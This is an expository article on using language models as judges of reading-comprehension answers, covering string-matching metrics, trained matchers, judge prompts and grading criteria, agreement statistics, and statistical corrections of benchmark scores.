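# Language models as judges of reading-comprehension answers, and how reliable their judgements are

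## Reading-comprehension tests and why string matching misgrades them

Machine reading comprehension is the task of answering questions about a given text. Researchers use it to measure how well a computer program understands what it reads. The program gets a text and a question and returns an answer, which a grader compares with one that a person has already recorded as correct. Most such programs are now language models, neural networks that learn from large bodies of writing to predict how a text continues. The grader used to be a short script that compared strings of characters. Since 2023 it has often been a second language model, so the reliability of many published scores depends on how accurately that model grades.

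The answering model takes the test, and the judge model grades it. The passage is the text, whether it is a paragraph or a whole book, and the reference answer is the recorded answer.

### Answer formats and datasets

Multiple choice is the easiest format to grade because the script only has to check which option the answering model picked. Another common format is the span, a stretch of words that the answering model copies out of the passage. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) counted easier grading among the benefits of spans. *MOCHA* (Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2020) agreed that both formats are easy to grade, but noted that they restrict what a test can ask and what a model can reply. A span test can't include a question that no stretch of the passage answers. Free-form answers lift that restriction because the answering model writes in its own words, but they are much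 harder to grade.

Six datasets recur in the research on judge models:

- SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, has 107,785 questions that paid online workers wrote about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. Every answer is a span.
- Quoref has more than 24,000 questions, also with span answers, that mostly turn on working out which words refer to the same person or thing. In one example from Dasigi, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Quoref*, the reader has to see that "her mother" in a sentence about Diana means Hippolyta.
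- DROP has 96,567 questions that call for counting, sorting or arithmetic, many of them about American football games. Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *DROP*, allowed spans, numbers and dates as answers, and about two thirds are numbers.
- HotpotQA, which Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, introduced, has about 113,000 "multi-hop" questions, meant to require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. It is still in use: *KGCaRe* (2026), a paper on question answering with knowledge graphs, reports results on 500 of its questions.
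- 2WikiMultiHopQA has 192,606 multi-hop questions. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, generated them from templates, partly because earlier analyses had found that many HotpotQA questions need no multi-hop reasoning. The answers average 1.94 words.
- NarrativeQA has 46,765 questions about books and film scripts that average roughly 60,000 words. Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues (2017), in *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge*, asked for free-form answers. These are short, under five words on average, yet fewer than a third of them appear word for word in the story.

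### Supplied passage, retrieved text or memory

Much of the evidence on judge models comes from tests that supply no passage. HotpotQA is a first step in that direction. In its easier setting, the answering model gets ten paragraphs, two of which hold the answer. In the harder one, it has to find the right text among the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. A third arrangement supplies no text, and the model answers from memory.

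*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) took this last approach, using questions from trivia and quiz-league websites. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) compared OpenAI's InstructGPT, which answered from memory, with ten systems that search for text.

A passage narrows the range of plausible answers, as Kamalloo and colleagues note. Without one, a model can easily give a correct answer that nobody recorded. One of their questions asks for a former name of Beijing. The reference answer is "Peking", but a model answered "Jicheng", which is also correct. The grader cannot tell this from the question or the reference, so it has to know it or look it up. A judge model's accuracy on such questions therefore depends on its knowledge of the world as well as its skill at comparing answers. That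 accuracy may understate how well the same judge would grade short answers about a supplied passage, and it does not show whether the judge would notice a claim that the passage does not support.

### Exact match, token F1 and "contains"

Let $A$ be the set of reference answers to a question and $c$ the answer to be graded. The SQuAD script first puts everything in lower case and removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is then

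$$\mathrm{EM}(c) = 1 \text{ if } c \in A, \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Write $|c|$ and $|a|$ for the number of words in the answer and in a reference, and $|a \cap c|$ for the number they share. Precision is the shared part of the answer, $P = |a \cap c| / |c|$. Recall is the shared part of the reference, $R = |a \cap c| / |a|$. F1 is their harmonic mean, for whichever reference fits best:

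$$F_1(c) = \max_{a \in A} \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \max_{a \in A} \frac{2\,|a \cap c|}{|a| + |c|}.$$

Thakur and colleagues also ran a looser test than exact match, called "contains". It returns 1 if at least one reference answer is a substring of the model's answer, ignoring case, and 0 otherwise. For all three measures, a model's score on a dataset is its average over the dataset's questions.

Three answers show how these measures go wrong. The first two are language-model answers from *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025), with the second cut to its final clause. The third is an invented variation.

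| Reference answer | Answer | Correct? | Exact match | F1 | Contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Two field goals between 25 and 40 yards were made | yes | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 30 April | The takeover ended on 30 April 1916 | yes | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 30 April 1916 | 29 April 1916 | no | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

In the first row, none of the answer's ten words is the token "2", so the overlap is empty. "Contains" gives the right verdict, but only by luck, because the "2" it finds is the first digit of "25". It would also accept "Seven field goals between 25 and 40 yards were made".

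In the second row, six words remain after the script removes "the". Two of them are in the reference, so precision is 2/6. Recall is 2/2, and F1 is 0.5.

In the third row, two of the three words in each answer match, which gives an F1 of 0.67, so a wrong answer outscores two right ones. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored people on SQuAD by comparing one person's answer with the others', people reached only 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1, mostly because they included or left out inessential words. Their example is "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". That pair also has an F1 of 0.67, so no pass mark can accept this harmless variation and reject the wrong date.

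DROP's version of F1 corrects one kind of grading error. Dua and colleagues set the score to 0 when the numbers in the answer and the reference do not match, however many other words overlap.

*Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) lists other examples from SQuAD. "P is not equal to NP" scores above 0.8 against the reference "NP is not equal to co-NP", though it is a different claim, while "0.5–1.4 m" scores 0 against "50–140 cm", which is the same length. "Secondary school" is a fair substitute for "secondary school teachers" only because the question asked which types of teachers were retiring. "Queen Bees" can stand for "women" only because the passage uses it as a metaphor. The last two cases are the most difficult for string matching because whether the answer is right depends on the question or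 the passage, which the formulas don't include.

### Why longer answers made it worse

These faults did little to slow progress while models copied spans from the passage, because the answer and the reference then came from the same text and tended to have similar lengths. Scores climbed quickly. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), models passed the human F1 score on SQuAD 1.1 in September 2018.

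Models that generate text, and chat models above all, tend to answer in sentences. Exact match then fails almost by construction. F1 falls with every added word, even when the answer repeats the reference in full. If the reference has $r$ words and the answer contains all of them among $n$ words, recall is 1, precision is $r/n$, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{n+r}.$$

A correct ten-word sentence gets an F1 of 0.33 when the reference has two words, as is typical of 2WikiMultiHopQA. The full version of the answer in the second row of the table explains how the model inferred the date and has 32 words after normalisation. Its F1 is 0.12, although it is just as correct as the short version. "Contains" handles long answers better, but a long answer is more likely to include the reference by accident, and one that names several possibilities can pass without choosing any of them.

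String matching can change how models rank, because it takes more points off models that give longer answers. Ho and colleagues (2025) tested two sizes of Qwen 2, with 7 and 72 billion parameters. Exact match scored the smaller model higher on DROP (18.1% to 13.9%), HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, but all three of the study's main judge models scored the larger one higher on every dataset. The most likely explanation is that exact match was partly measuring how briefly each model answers.

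Kamalloo and colleagues found that, in one setting, human graders accepted 71.4% of InstructGPT's answers while exact match accepted 12.6%. They also examined why exact match rejected 493 answers that people accepted. Half were equivalent in meaning to the reference, including answers that contained the reference word for word inside an explanation. About a fifth were answers to questions with several acceptable answers, such as requests for an example of something. Another 15% differed from the reference in how specific they were, as with "1960" and "July 4, 1960". The remaining 14% or so came from problems in the dataset, where the question was ambiguous or the reference was wrong. A better way of comparing answers cannot fix a wrong reference, and neither can a judge model that treats the reference as correct.

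### Trained matchers before prompted judges

Researchers were training models to grade answers well before chat models became common. To build one such model, LERC, Chen and colleagues collected about 40,000 candidate answers on six datasets, including NarrativeQA, DROP and Quoref. Online workers, who could also see the question and passage, scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how closely it captured the reference answer. The team then trained BERT, a language model suited to classifying text rather than writing it, in two stages. They trained it first to predict which of two options correctly answered a multiple-choice question, and then to predict the workers' scores.

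On datasets it was not trained on, LERC's scores had an average correlation of 0.75 with the human scores, where 1 would be perfect. METEOR, one of the measures NarrativeQA uses, did best among the word-overlap measures compared, at 0.62.

LERC makes some familiar errors. It gave 5.0 to the answer "19" where the reference was "18", and 1.0 to "a gypsy kid" where the reference was "Pablo", although the passage calls Pablo a gypsy boy. The second error fits the same paper's finding that, without the multiple-choice practice, showing the model the question and passage did not improve its correlation with human scores, which was 0.73 with them and 0.74 with only the reference and answer. Chen and colleagues suspect that the models of the time produced few answers that require the passage to grade, so even the full LERC may have learned to do without it.

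BEM, short for BERT matching, replaced the five-point scale with a yes-or-no decision. Bulian and colleagues asked raters whether an answer conveyed at least the same information as the reference, without leaving out anything important or adding anything misleading. An answer that improves on the reference therefore gets full credit, which neither exact match nor F1 allows. The researchers trained BERT on 9,090 of these ratings, all for SQuAD answers that did not match the reference exactly. On new pairs of answers and references, BEM agreed with the raters about 90% of the time. F1 agreed with them 76% of the time with a pass mark of 0.5, and 83% with the pass mark that worked best on the training data. BEM's input includes the question but not the passage, because adding the passage lowered its accuracy slightly.

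BEM's weakness is its narrow training data. *CFMatch* (2024), which presents a later matcher, criticises BERT-based graders trained only on SQuAD, and Bulian and colleagues had already warned that BEM was trained only on answers copied from a passage. When a generative model adds a detail, such as a middle name or a more precise date, BEM generally accepts the answer whether or not the passage supports the addition. In the takeover example, the added year, 1916, is correct, but BEM would probably have accepted a wrong year too.

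## How a judge model is prompted and what it is asked to grade

LERC and BEM learned what counts as correct from thousands of human ratings, whereas a prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that gets its standard from a few lines of instructions sent with the answer. Rewriting the instructions changes the standard, so two scores from the same judge model may be based on different definitions of a correct answer.

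### One grading call

A script still runs the grading, but it now leaves the comparison to the judge model. Take the question about when the takeover ended, where the reference answer is "30 April" and the answering model replied in two long sentences. Ho and colleagues (2025) put all of this into one prompt:

- a line telling the judge that it is an expert in question answering
- definitions of the labels CORRECT and INCORRECT
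- six graded examples
- the question, the reference answer, the answering model's reply and the passage

The judge writes its label between two tags. The script finds the tags, records 1 for CORRECT and 0 for INCORRECT, and averages these numbers over all the questions.

Six graded examples in the prompt show the judge how strict to be. "American" passes where the reference answer is "United States", and so does a full sentence that ends in the right birth year, but a wrong birthday fails. Ho and colleagues picked four of the examples by hand from a simple model's answers and took the other two from an earlier paper. They left the passages out of the examples to keep the prompt short.

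Some answers need editing before a judge model grades them. In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) built EVOUNA, a collection of human-graded answers from five question-answering systems. One system, Microsoft's Bing Chat, listed its web sources and sometimes ended by offering to say more. The researchers deleted both, because the judge might answer a closing question instead of grading.

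Other scripts extract the final answer and send only that to the judge, as in *Cortex* (2026), a paper on storing context in a model's parameters. Extraction can also fail. *xFinder* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) examined evaluation frameworks that search for fixed patterns such as "The answer is". Three of these frameworks scored the same model at 80.3%, 77.0% and 2.2% on the same mathematics benchmark.

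Many questions have several reference answers. Kamalloo and colleagues ran BEM once for each reference and accepted an answer that matched any of them. Wang and colleagues put all the references into one prompt, separated by slashes. For one dataset, *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) used only the best reference for each question, on the assumption that its judge, GPT-5-mini, could recognise equivalent answers by itself.

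The script then has to extract the verdict from the judge's response. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* that "Response 1 is better" and "The better one is response 1" mean the same thing. A script that searches for only one of these phrases will miss the other, so most prompts ask for a single word or letter. Constrained decoding is stricter: software blocks every next token that would break the required format. This guarantees a readable verdict, but Gu and colleagues warn that it can lower the quality of the output.

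If the script still finds no verdict, it needs a default grade. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* counts such cases as "not attempted", which records the judge's formatting failure as an abstention by the answering model.

### Turning three labels into a score

With two labels the score is a plain average. A third label for declining to answer complicates this. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, used one for SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of 4,326 short factual questions with no passage. Let $c$ be the share of questions answered correctly and $w$ the share answered incorrectly, with the rest not attempted. The score is the harmonic mean of $c$ and $c/(c+w)$, the accuracy on attempted questions:

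$$F = \frac{2c}{1 + c + w}.$$

This F-score differs from token F1 because it counts whole answers, not words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had $c = 0.289$ and $w = 0.361$, so its score was 0.350. If the judge had labelled enough of the wrong answers "not attempted" to lower $w$ to 0.261, the score would have risen to 0.373 with the same number of correct answers.

Wei and colleagues also suggest subtracting a penalty $p$ for each wrong answer, which gives a score of $c - pw$. With $p = 9$, a model needs to get more than 90% of its attempts right to score above zero, and the same relabelling would add 0.9 to its score. Whether the judge marks a response as a wrong answer or a non-answer then affects the score far more than most of its other decisions.

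### What each format can measure

Reference-based grading is only one way to use a judge. The others give it different material and answer different questions.

| Format | What the judge gets | What the verdict can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Reference-based grading | question, reference answer, one answer | whether the answer agrees with the recorded one |
| Grading without a reference | question, one answer, perhaps the passage | whether the judge itself considers the answer right |
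| Scoring on a rubric | one answer and a list of qualities, each with a scale | how good the answer is on each quality |
| Pairwise comparison | question and two answers | which answer is better |
| Checking against the passage | passage and one answer | whether the passage supports the answer |

Reference-based grading suits short answers because the judge doesn't have to work out the correct answer itself. Without a reference, the judge must answer the question from the passage or from memory, so a model that would fail the test is a poor choice of judge. The human graders in Kamalloo and colleagues' study worked without a reference, but they could use a search engine.

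Rubrics are more useful for long answers. Gu and colleagues reproduce a template for rating a news summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities. It is much less clear what a 3 would mean for "29 April 1916", which is close to the reference answer of "30 April 1916" but wrong.

In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers instead of scoring each on a scale. Gu and colleagues cite evidence that judges agree with people more often on comparisons than on scores. The drawback is that the better answer may still be wrong. Some prompts allow a tie, and some distinguish "both good" from "both bad", which gives some of the missing information about whether the answers are right. The verdict can also depend on which answer comes first.

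Checking an answer against the passage measures its faithfulness. One template in the survey uses the wording "Is the sentence supported by the article?" An answer can pass this check without answering the question. For example, "The takeover started on 27 April" is supported by the passage but doesn't answer a question about when the takeover ended. Some long-document benchmarks therefore check separately whether an answer responds to the request.

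### Reference-based prompts from 2023 to 2026

Kamalloo and colleagues used a very short prompt. It lists the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer on three lines, followed only by "Is candidate correct?" For the question about Beijing's former name, this doesn't specify whether "Jicheng" must match the reference answer, "Peking", or only be true. The researchers left the prompt loose partly on purpose, because they wanted the judge to use information from its training.

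The EVOUNA prompt is narrower. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether the answer was "correct according to the question and golden answers", and told it to answer Yes or No. GPT-3.5 did not always follow the prompt. For example, it accepted Bidhan Chandra Roy as the first chief minister of West Bengal although the reference answer was Prafulla Chandra Ghosh. Wang and colleagues suspect it may have relied on its own knowledge and overlooked the reference, but could not establish the cause.

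Ho and colleagues defined both labels. An answer is CORRECT if it "matches the gold answer or is a valid alternative", such as another way of writing a name. In ambiguous cases, the judge should use the passage to decide. Neither rule covers an answer that gives only part of the gold answer.

SimpleQA, by Wei and colleagues, defines a correct answer as one that contains the whole reference answer and does not contradict it. Any contradiction, even a hedged one, makes an answer incorrect. An answer that leaves out part of the reference without contradicting it counts as not attempted.

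Hedging alone does not make an answer wrong. The prompt, which *Seeking and Updating with Live Visual Knowledge* (2025) reprints, includes a graded example about the names of Barack Obama's children. In that example, an answer that gives both names but adds that the speaker is not sure is marked correct. *LiveNewsBench* (2026), a test of web search on recent news, reuses the prompt template.

Newer prompts often keep the three labels but change what they mean. The October 2026 prompt in *Cortex* defines an incorrect answer as one that is "wrong, incomplete, contradictory, or adds a false claim", and reserves the third label for refusals and answers too vague to make a factual claim. Wei and colleagues' definition instead makes an incomplete answer a non-answer. Like *Cortex*, *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (2025) counts incomplete answers as incorrect, including "Malia" alone.

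*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) accepts an answer that "matches, implies or covers" the reference, and counts even a random guess as an attempt.

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) wrote separate GPT-5 prompts for different kinds of question. If a question has one answer, the judge is told to mark a reply incorrect when it offers several different candidates. If a question has several answers, the reply may name any of them, as long as every item it names is on the list of correct answers. The second rule suits these questions because the researchers had rewritten them to ask for a single example, such as one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. If a question asked for both factions, the same rule would accept a reply that named only one.

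### Where the criteria conflict

Prompts for judge models draw on five criteria: whether the answer means the same as the reference, is complete, adds nothing wrong, is supported by the passage and has the right level of detail. These criteria lead to the same grade for most short answers, but can lead to different grades when an answer contains more or less information than the reference.

*CFMatch* examined 250 answers by hand and found that 52.4% were correct and included information that the reference answer did not. A judge that accepted only answers with exactly the same content as the reference would reject all of these.

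The prompts differ on whether extra information in an answer has to be true. The grading rules in *PEDANTS* (2024) allow it only if it is factually correct. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) has graders compare meaning "regardless of additional details" and ignore their own knowledge. Under those instructions, a false addition passes unless it changes the core meaning or contradicts the text the grader is given. Wang and colleagues' human graders followed a similar rule, grading the direct answer and disregarding mistakes in the explanation after it.

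Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found that SimpleQA's grader gave conflicting verdicts when it repeatedly graded answers that were correct but included an extra detail contradicting the question. For example, when asked who governed Assam from 16 February to 27 May 1949, a model correctly named Sri Prakasa but added that he stayed in office until May 1950.

Grading rules also differ on how much detail an answer needs. *PEDANTS* accepts a less detailed answer if it includes what the question requires, so "The Late Show" can stand for "The Late Show with James Corden". Wang and colleagues accept "Canada" as the place where a programme was filmed, unless the question asks for a state or a city. If a question asks for four names, however, an answer that gives only one is wrong. Under all these rules, the detail required depends on the question, whereas under Wei and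 colleagues' definition it depends on the reference answer.

Numerical answers need a separate grading rule. The SimpleQA template requires an answer to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference, so for a reference of 120k, 115k passes and 113k fails. This rule is ambiguous when the number of significant figures is unclear. For example, one reference says the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon classified 200 stars per hour, and a model answered 180. That answer is correct if only the 2 is significant, because 180 rounds to 200, and wrong otherwise. Haas and colleagues replaced the rule with explicit ranges. For the longitude of Lilongwe, 33.7738, they accept anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022.

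A one-word verdict doesn't show which criterion an answer failed. When human raters in Bulian and colleagues' study found an answer related to the reference but not good enough to replace it, they answered two more questions, one about omissions and one about additions. A judge prompt could include the same questions, though the output would be longer.

### One answer under different criteria

One of Ho and colleagues' questions asks for the profession of a man who made a 2005 album with Marc Predka. The reference answer is "professional wrestler, actor, and hip hop musician", and the answering model replied "hip hop artist". The verdict depends on the rule:

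| Criterion | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| At least the same information as the reference (Bulian and colleagues) | incorrect | two professions are missing |
| Full reference required, contradictions penalised (Wei and colleagues) | not attempted | the answer is incomplete but contradicts nothing |
| Incomplete answers are wrong (*Cortex*) | incorrect | two professions are missing |
| Matches, implies or covers the reference (*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*) | incorrect | a hip hop artist need not be a wrestler or an actor |
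| Every item given is on the list (Goloburda and colleagues) | correct | the only item given is on the list |
| Enough detail for the question (*PEDANTS*) | arguably correct | the question asks for "the profession", in the singular |
| Supported by the passage | correct | the passage supports the answer if it supports the reference |

Ho and colleagues' human grader rejected the answer, but their judge model, Qwen 2.5 72B, accepted it. Their comparison correctly counts this as a disagreement, but the instructions don't settle who was right, because that depends on whether the commas in the reference separate three required items or three acceptable ones. Someone has to decide which, and even a better judge model can't work this out from the reference alone.

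In an opposite case from the same study, a model was asked which profession Willi Forst and Elmer Clifton shared. It listed five, from actor to singer, where the reference has only "actor". The human grader again rejected the answer and Qwen accepted it. The subset rule would also reject it, because four of the five professions are not in the reference. A rule that ignores additional details would accept it.

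### Practical choices

Ho and colleagues send an answer to the judge only if it fails exact match. This saves calls to the judge and rarely lets a wrong answer pass. In EVOUNA, human graders marked as correct at least 99.6% of the answers that exact match accepted from the one system that gave very short answers. When Ho and colleagues ran their judges on every answer instead, scores moved by less than one percentage point for seven of the eight answering models. For the eighth, Mixtral, they rose by up to 3.6 points. Judging the exact matches cannot explain this rise, because they already had full credit, so something else must have differed between the two runs.

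Wang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 as a judge with prompts that asked for a reason either before or after the verdict. On Bing Chat's long answers to one set of questions, a plain yes-or-no prompt gave 69.5% agreement with human graders. Agreement fell to 55.6% when the judge gave its reason after the verdict and rose to 80.4% when it reasoned first. On very short answers, both versions did worse than the plain prompt, at 89.6% and 90.2% against 93.6%. A language model writes one token at a time, so a reason given after the verdict can't improve it, though this doesn't explain why agreement fell. These results are for a 2023 model. Newer judges such as GPT-5 usually reason before they reply, even if the prompt asks for only a label.

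Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. Wang and colleagues set it to 0, and Ho and colleagues used the equivalent, greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. This makes verdicts more repeatable but hides close calls. To find those, Haas and colleagues graded each answer ten times at a temperature of 2.0 and read the answers with the most divided verdicts. The difficult cases included answers with extra information or approximate numbers, as well as soft refusals, such as a reply that a television series never states how long a character worked in his department.

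Wang and colleagues recorded the exact judge model, text-davinci-003, and the date they ran it, 24 April 2023, but they warn that OpenAI's frequent updates rule out full reproduction. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a judge with downloadable weights, because they can keep the file. Ho and colleagues used only such models. Different judge models can also be given the same prompt. Wei and colleagues ran the SimpleQA template on a ChatGPT model, and a year later *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* ran it on GPT-5-mini.

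## What agreement figures and error rates imply for a benchmark score

A fixed prompt and a saved judge model make grades repeatable, but the grades can still be wrong. To find out how often they are, researchers ask people to grade a sample of the same answers and compare the two sets of grades, usually reporting the result as one agreement figure. A benchmark score, however, is the share of answers the judge accepts, and that share can be wrong even when the judge agrees with people on most answers.

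### Percent agreement, Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi

Percent agreement is the share of answers on which judge and human give the same verdict:

$$P_o = \frac{\text{right answers accepted} + \text{wrong answers rejected}}{\text{all answers}}.$$

"Right" here means that the human accepted the answer, so a human mistake counts against the judge.

Agreement can be high even for a useless judge when nearly all the answers are right. Suppose an answering model gets 95% of its answers right, and the judge accepts a random 95% of them. The judge's verdicts will still match the correct ones on $0.95 \times 0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.05$, or 90.5%, of the answers on average.

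Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement. Let $p$ be the share of answers that the human accepts and $s$ the share that the judge accepts. Two graders with these acceptance rates whose verdicts had nothing to do with each other would agree on a share $P_e$ of the answers, and kappa measures how far the real agreement exceeds it:

$$P_e = ps + (1-p)(1-s), \qquad \kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

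Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the random judge. Scott's pi uses the same fraction but calculates chance agreement as if both graders accepted answers at the average of their two rates, $m = (p+s)/2$, which gives $P_e = m^2 + (1-m)^2$.

Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi differ noticeably only when the judge is stricter or more lenient than the human graders. Take 100 answers, half of them right, and a judge that accepts all 50 right answers and 30 of the wrong ones. Agreement is 70%, kappa is 0.40 and pi is 0.34. Thakur and colleagues prefer pi because kappa's baseline allows for the difference in leniency, which is part of what the comparison should measure. However, one of their appendices prints Cohen's formula under Scott's name, so it isn't certain which they report.

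### Pearson and rank correlation

Some judges return a score instead of a verdict, and papers then often report Pearson's correlation between the judge's scores $x$ and the human scores $y$:

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(x, y)}{\sigma_x\,\sigma_y}.$$

The covariance, $\mathrm{cov}(x, y)$, is found by multiplying the judge score's distance from the judge's average by the human score's distance from the human average for each answer, then averaging these products. $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are the standard deviations of the two sets of scores. Because the formula uses only distances from each grader's own average, $r$ stays the same if the judge takes the same amount off every score. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, illustrate this with an imaginary judge that scores answers 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation with people is 0.95, but its kappa is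 only 0.45. They therefore use correlation only as a first filter for judges and then look at kappa.

Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, compares how a judge and humans rank the answering models. It suits a study meant only to find out which model is better. In the trivia study by Thakur and colleagues, the simple "contains" test ranked nine answering models almost exactly as people did, with a correlation of 0.99, even though its Scott's pi was only 0.64. Its mistakes affected all nine models in much the same way. But those models ranged from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters to GPT-4 Turbo, and ranking models that differ this much is much easier than ranking two whose scores are a point or two apart.

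### How error rates change the reported score

Two rates are more informative about a judge than any of these figures. Sensitivity, $\mathrm{Se}$, is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and specificity, $\mathrm{Sp}$, is the share of wrong answers that it rejects.

Let $p$ now be the answering model's true accuracy. The judge accepts a share $\mathrm{Se}$ of the right answers, which make up $p$ of the total. It also accepts a share $1-\mathrm{Sp}$ of the wrong answers, which make up $1-p$. The reported score is the sum:

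$$s = \mathrm{Se}\,p + (1-\mathrm{Sp})(1-p) = (1-\mathrm{Sp}) + (\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1)\,p.$$

For a judge with $\mathrm{Se} = 0.95$ and $\mathrm{Sp} = 0.85$, the reported score is $s = 0.15 + 0.80p$, where $p$ is the model's true accuracy. A model with a true accuracy of 50% gets a reported score of 55%, one with 70% gets 71%, and one with 90% gets 87%. Every gap between models shrinks by a fifth, so a real improvement of five points shows up as four.

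The factor 0.80 is $\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1$, which statisticians call Youden's $J$. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the direction of the error depends on the model's true accuracy. A judge's score is too high for models whose accuracy is below $(1-\mathrm{Sp})/(2-\mathrm{Se}-\mathrm{Sp})$, which is 75% for this judge, and too low for models above it. Near that point the two kinds of mistake cancel out, so a judge whose score for one model matches the human score may still be well off for another.

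A judge's agreement figures also depend on which model wrote the answers. The table shows 400 answers from a model that gets 70% right and 400 from one that gets 95% right.

| | True accuracy 70% | True accuracy 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 266 | 361 |
| Right answers rejected | 14 | 19 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 18 | 3 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 102 | 17 |
| Reported score | 71% | 91% |
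| Percent agreement | 92% | 94.5% |
| Chance agreement | 58.4% | 86.9% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.81 | 0.58 |

Percent agreement rises and kappa falls, although $\mathrm{Se}$ and $\mathrm{Sp}$ haven't changed. Many papers, including *Judge's Verdict*, still use a 1977 scale on which a kappa of 0.81 is "almost perfect" and 0.58 only "moderate". Two kappas are therefore hard to compare unless the two sets of judged answers were correct at about the same rate.

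Percent agreement limits how far off a score can be. The error in the score is the share of answers wrongly accepted minus the share wrongly rejected, while the disagreement is the sum of the two. With 92% agreement, the score can be at most 8 points off, which happens only if all the mistakes go the same way. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) applies this limit to rankings. If we know only that agreement is $A$ for both models, the reported order is guaranteed to be correct only when their true accuracies differ by more than $2(1-A)$. That is 16 points at 92% agreement, and a two-point gap would need 99% agreement.

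Thakur and colleagues report that even judges with over 90% agreement can give scores that are more than 10 points off. On a single set of answers, the error in the score can't exceed the rate of disagreement, so their agreement figures are presumably averages over several answering models.

### Correcting the score with a human-graded sample

Solving the equation for $p$ removes the bias:

$$p = \frac{s + \mathrm{Sp} - 1}{\mathrm{Se} + \mathrm{Sp} - 1}.$$

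The Rogan-Gladen correction changes a reported score of 87% to $(0.87 - 0.15)/0.80$, or 90%. It is named after a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. $\mathrm{Se}$ and $\mathrm{Sp}$ must be estimated from answers that both the judge and a person have graded.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to verdicts from GPT-5.4, which judged whether pairs of items from peer reviews were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the model had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, and the researchers used these rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. To get a confidence interval, they repeated the whole calculation 10,000 times, each time redrawing the papers and both error rates at random. The interval therefore reflects uncertainty in the error rates as well as in the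 larger set of pairs.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) measures the judge's bias directly instead of using its error rates. Suppose the judge grades all 1,200 answers in a benchmark, and people grade a random 200 of them. The judge accepts 71% of the other 1,000. On the 200, it wrongly accepts 9 and wrongly rejects 7, so it accepts two more answers than people do, a bias of one percentage point. Subtracting that from 71% gives a PPI estimate of 70%.

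With $\bar{h}$ and $\bar{j}$ for the shares of the small sample that people and the judge accept, and $s$ for the share of the other answers that the judge accepts, the estimate is $\bar{h} + (s - \bar{j})$. A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight:

$$\hat{p} = \bar{h} + \lambda\,(s - \bar{j}).$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the estimator does not use the judge's verdicts, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is ordinary PPI. The best value of $\lambda$ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones, and here it is about 0.68.

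Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give variance formulas for all three methods. For the benchmark of 1,200 answers, the formulas lead to these 95% intervals:

| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 200 human grades, no judge | 70% ± 6.4 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 70% ± 5.8 points |
| PPI | 70% ± 4.8 points |
| PPI++ | 70% ± 4.3 points |

The order of the last three follows from results by Chen and colleagues (2026), who proved that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples, and that PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any method can be in this setting. The intervals become less reliable when the human sample is small. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which presents a software library for these methods, recommends resampling instead of the usual normal approximation in that case.

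The Rogan-Gladen correction can give a worse estimate than human grading alone, because dividing by $J$ magnifies every sampling error. Lee and colleagues calculated that, with $\mathrm{Se}$ and $\mathrm{Sp}$ both at 0.90 and unlimited judge-graded answers, the correction does better only if the true accuracy is between about 17% and 83%. They also checked seven judge models, using people's choices between two chatbot replies as the truth, and none was accurate enough for the correction to beat human grading alone. On an easier set of comparisons, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

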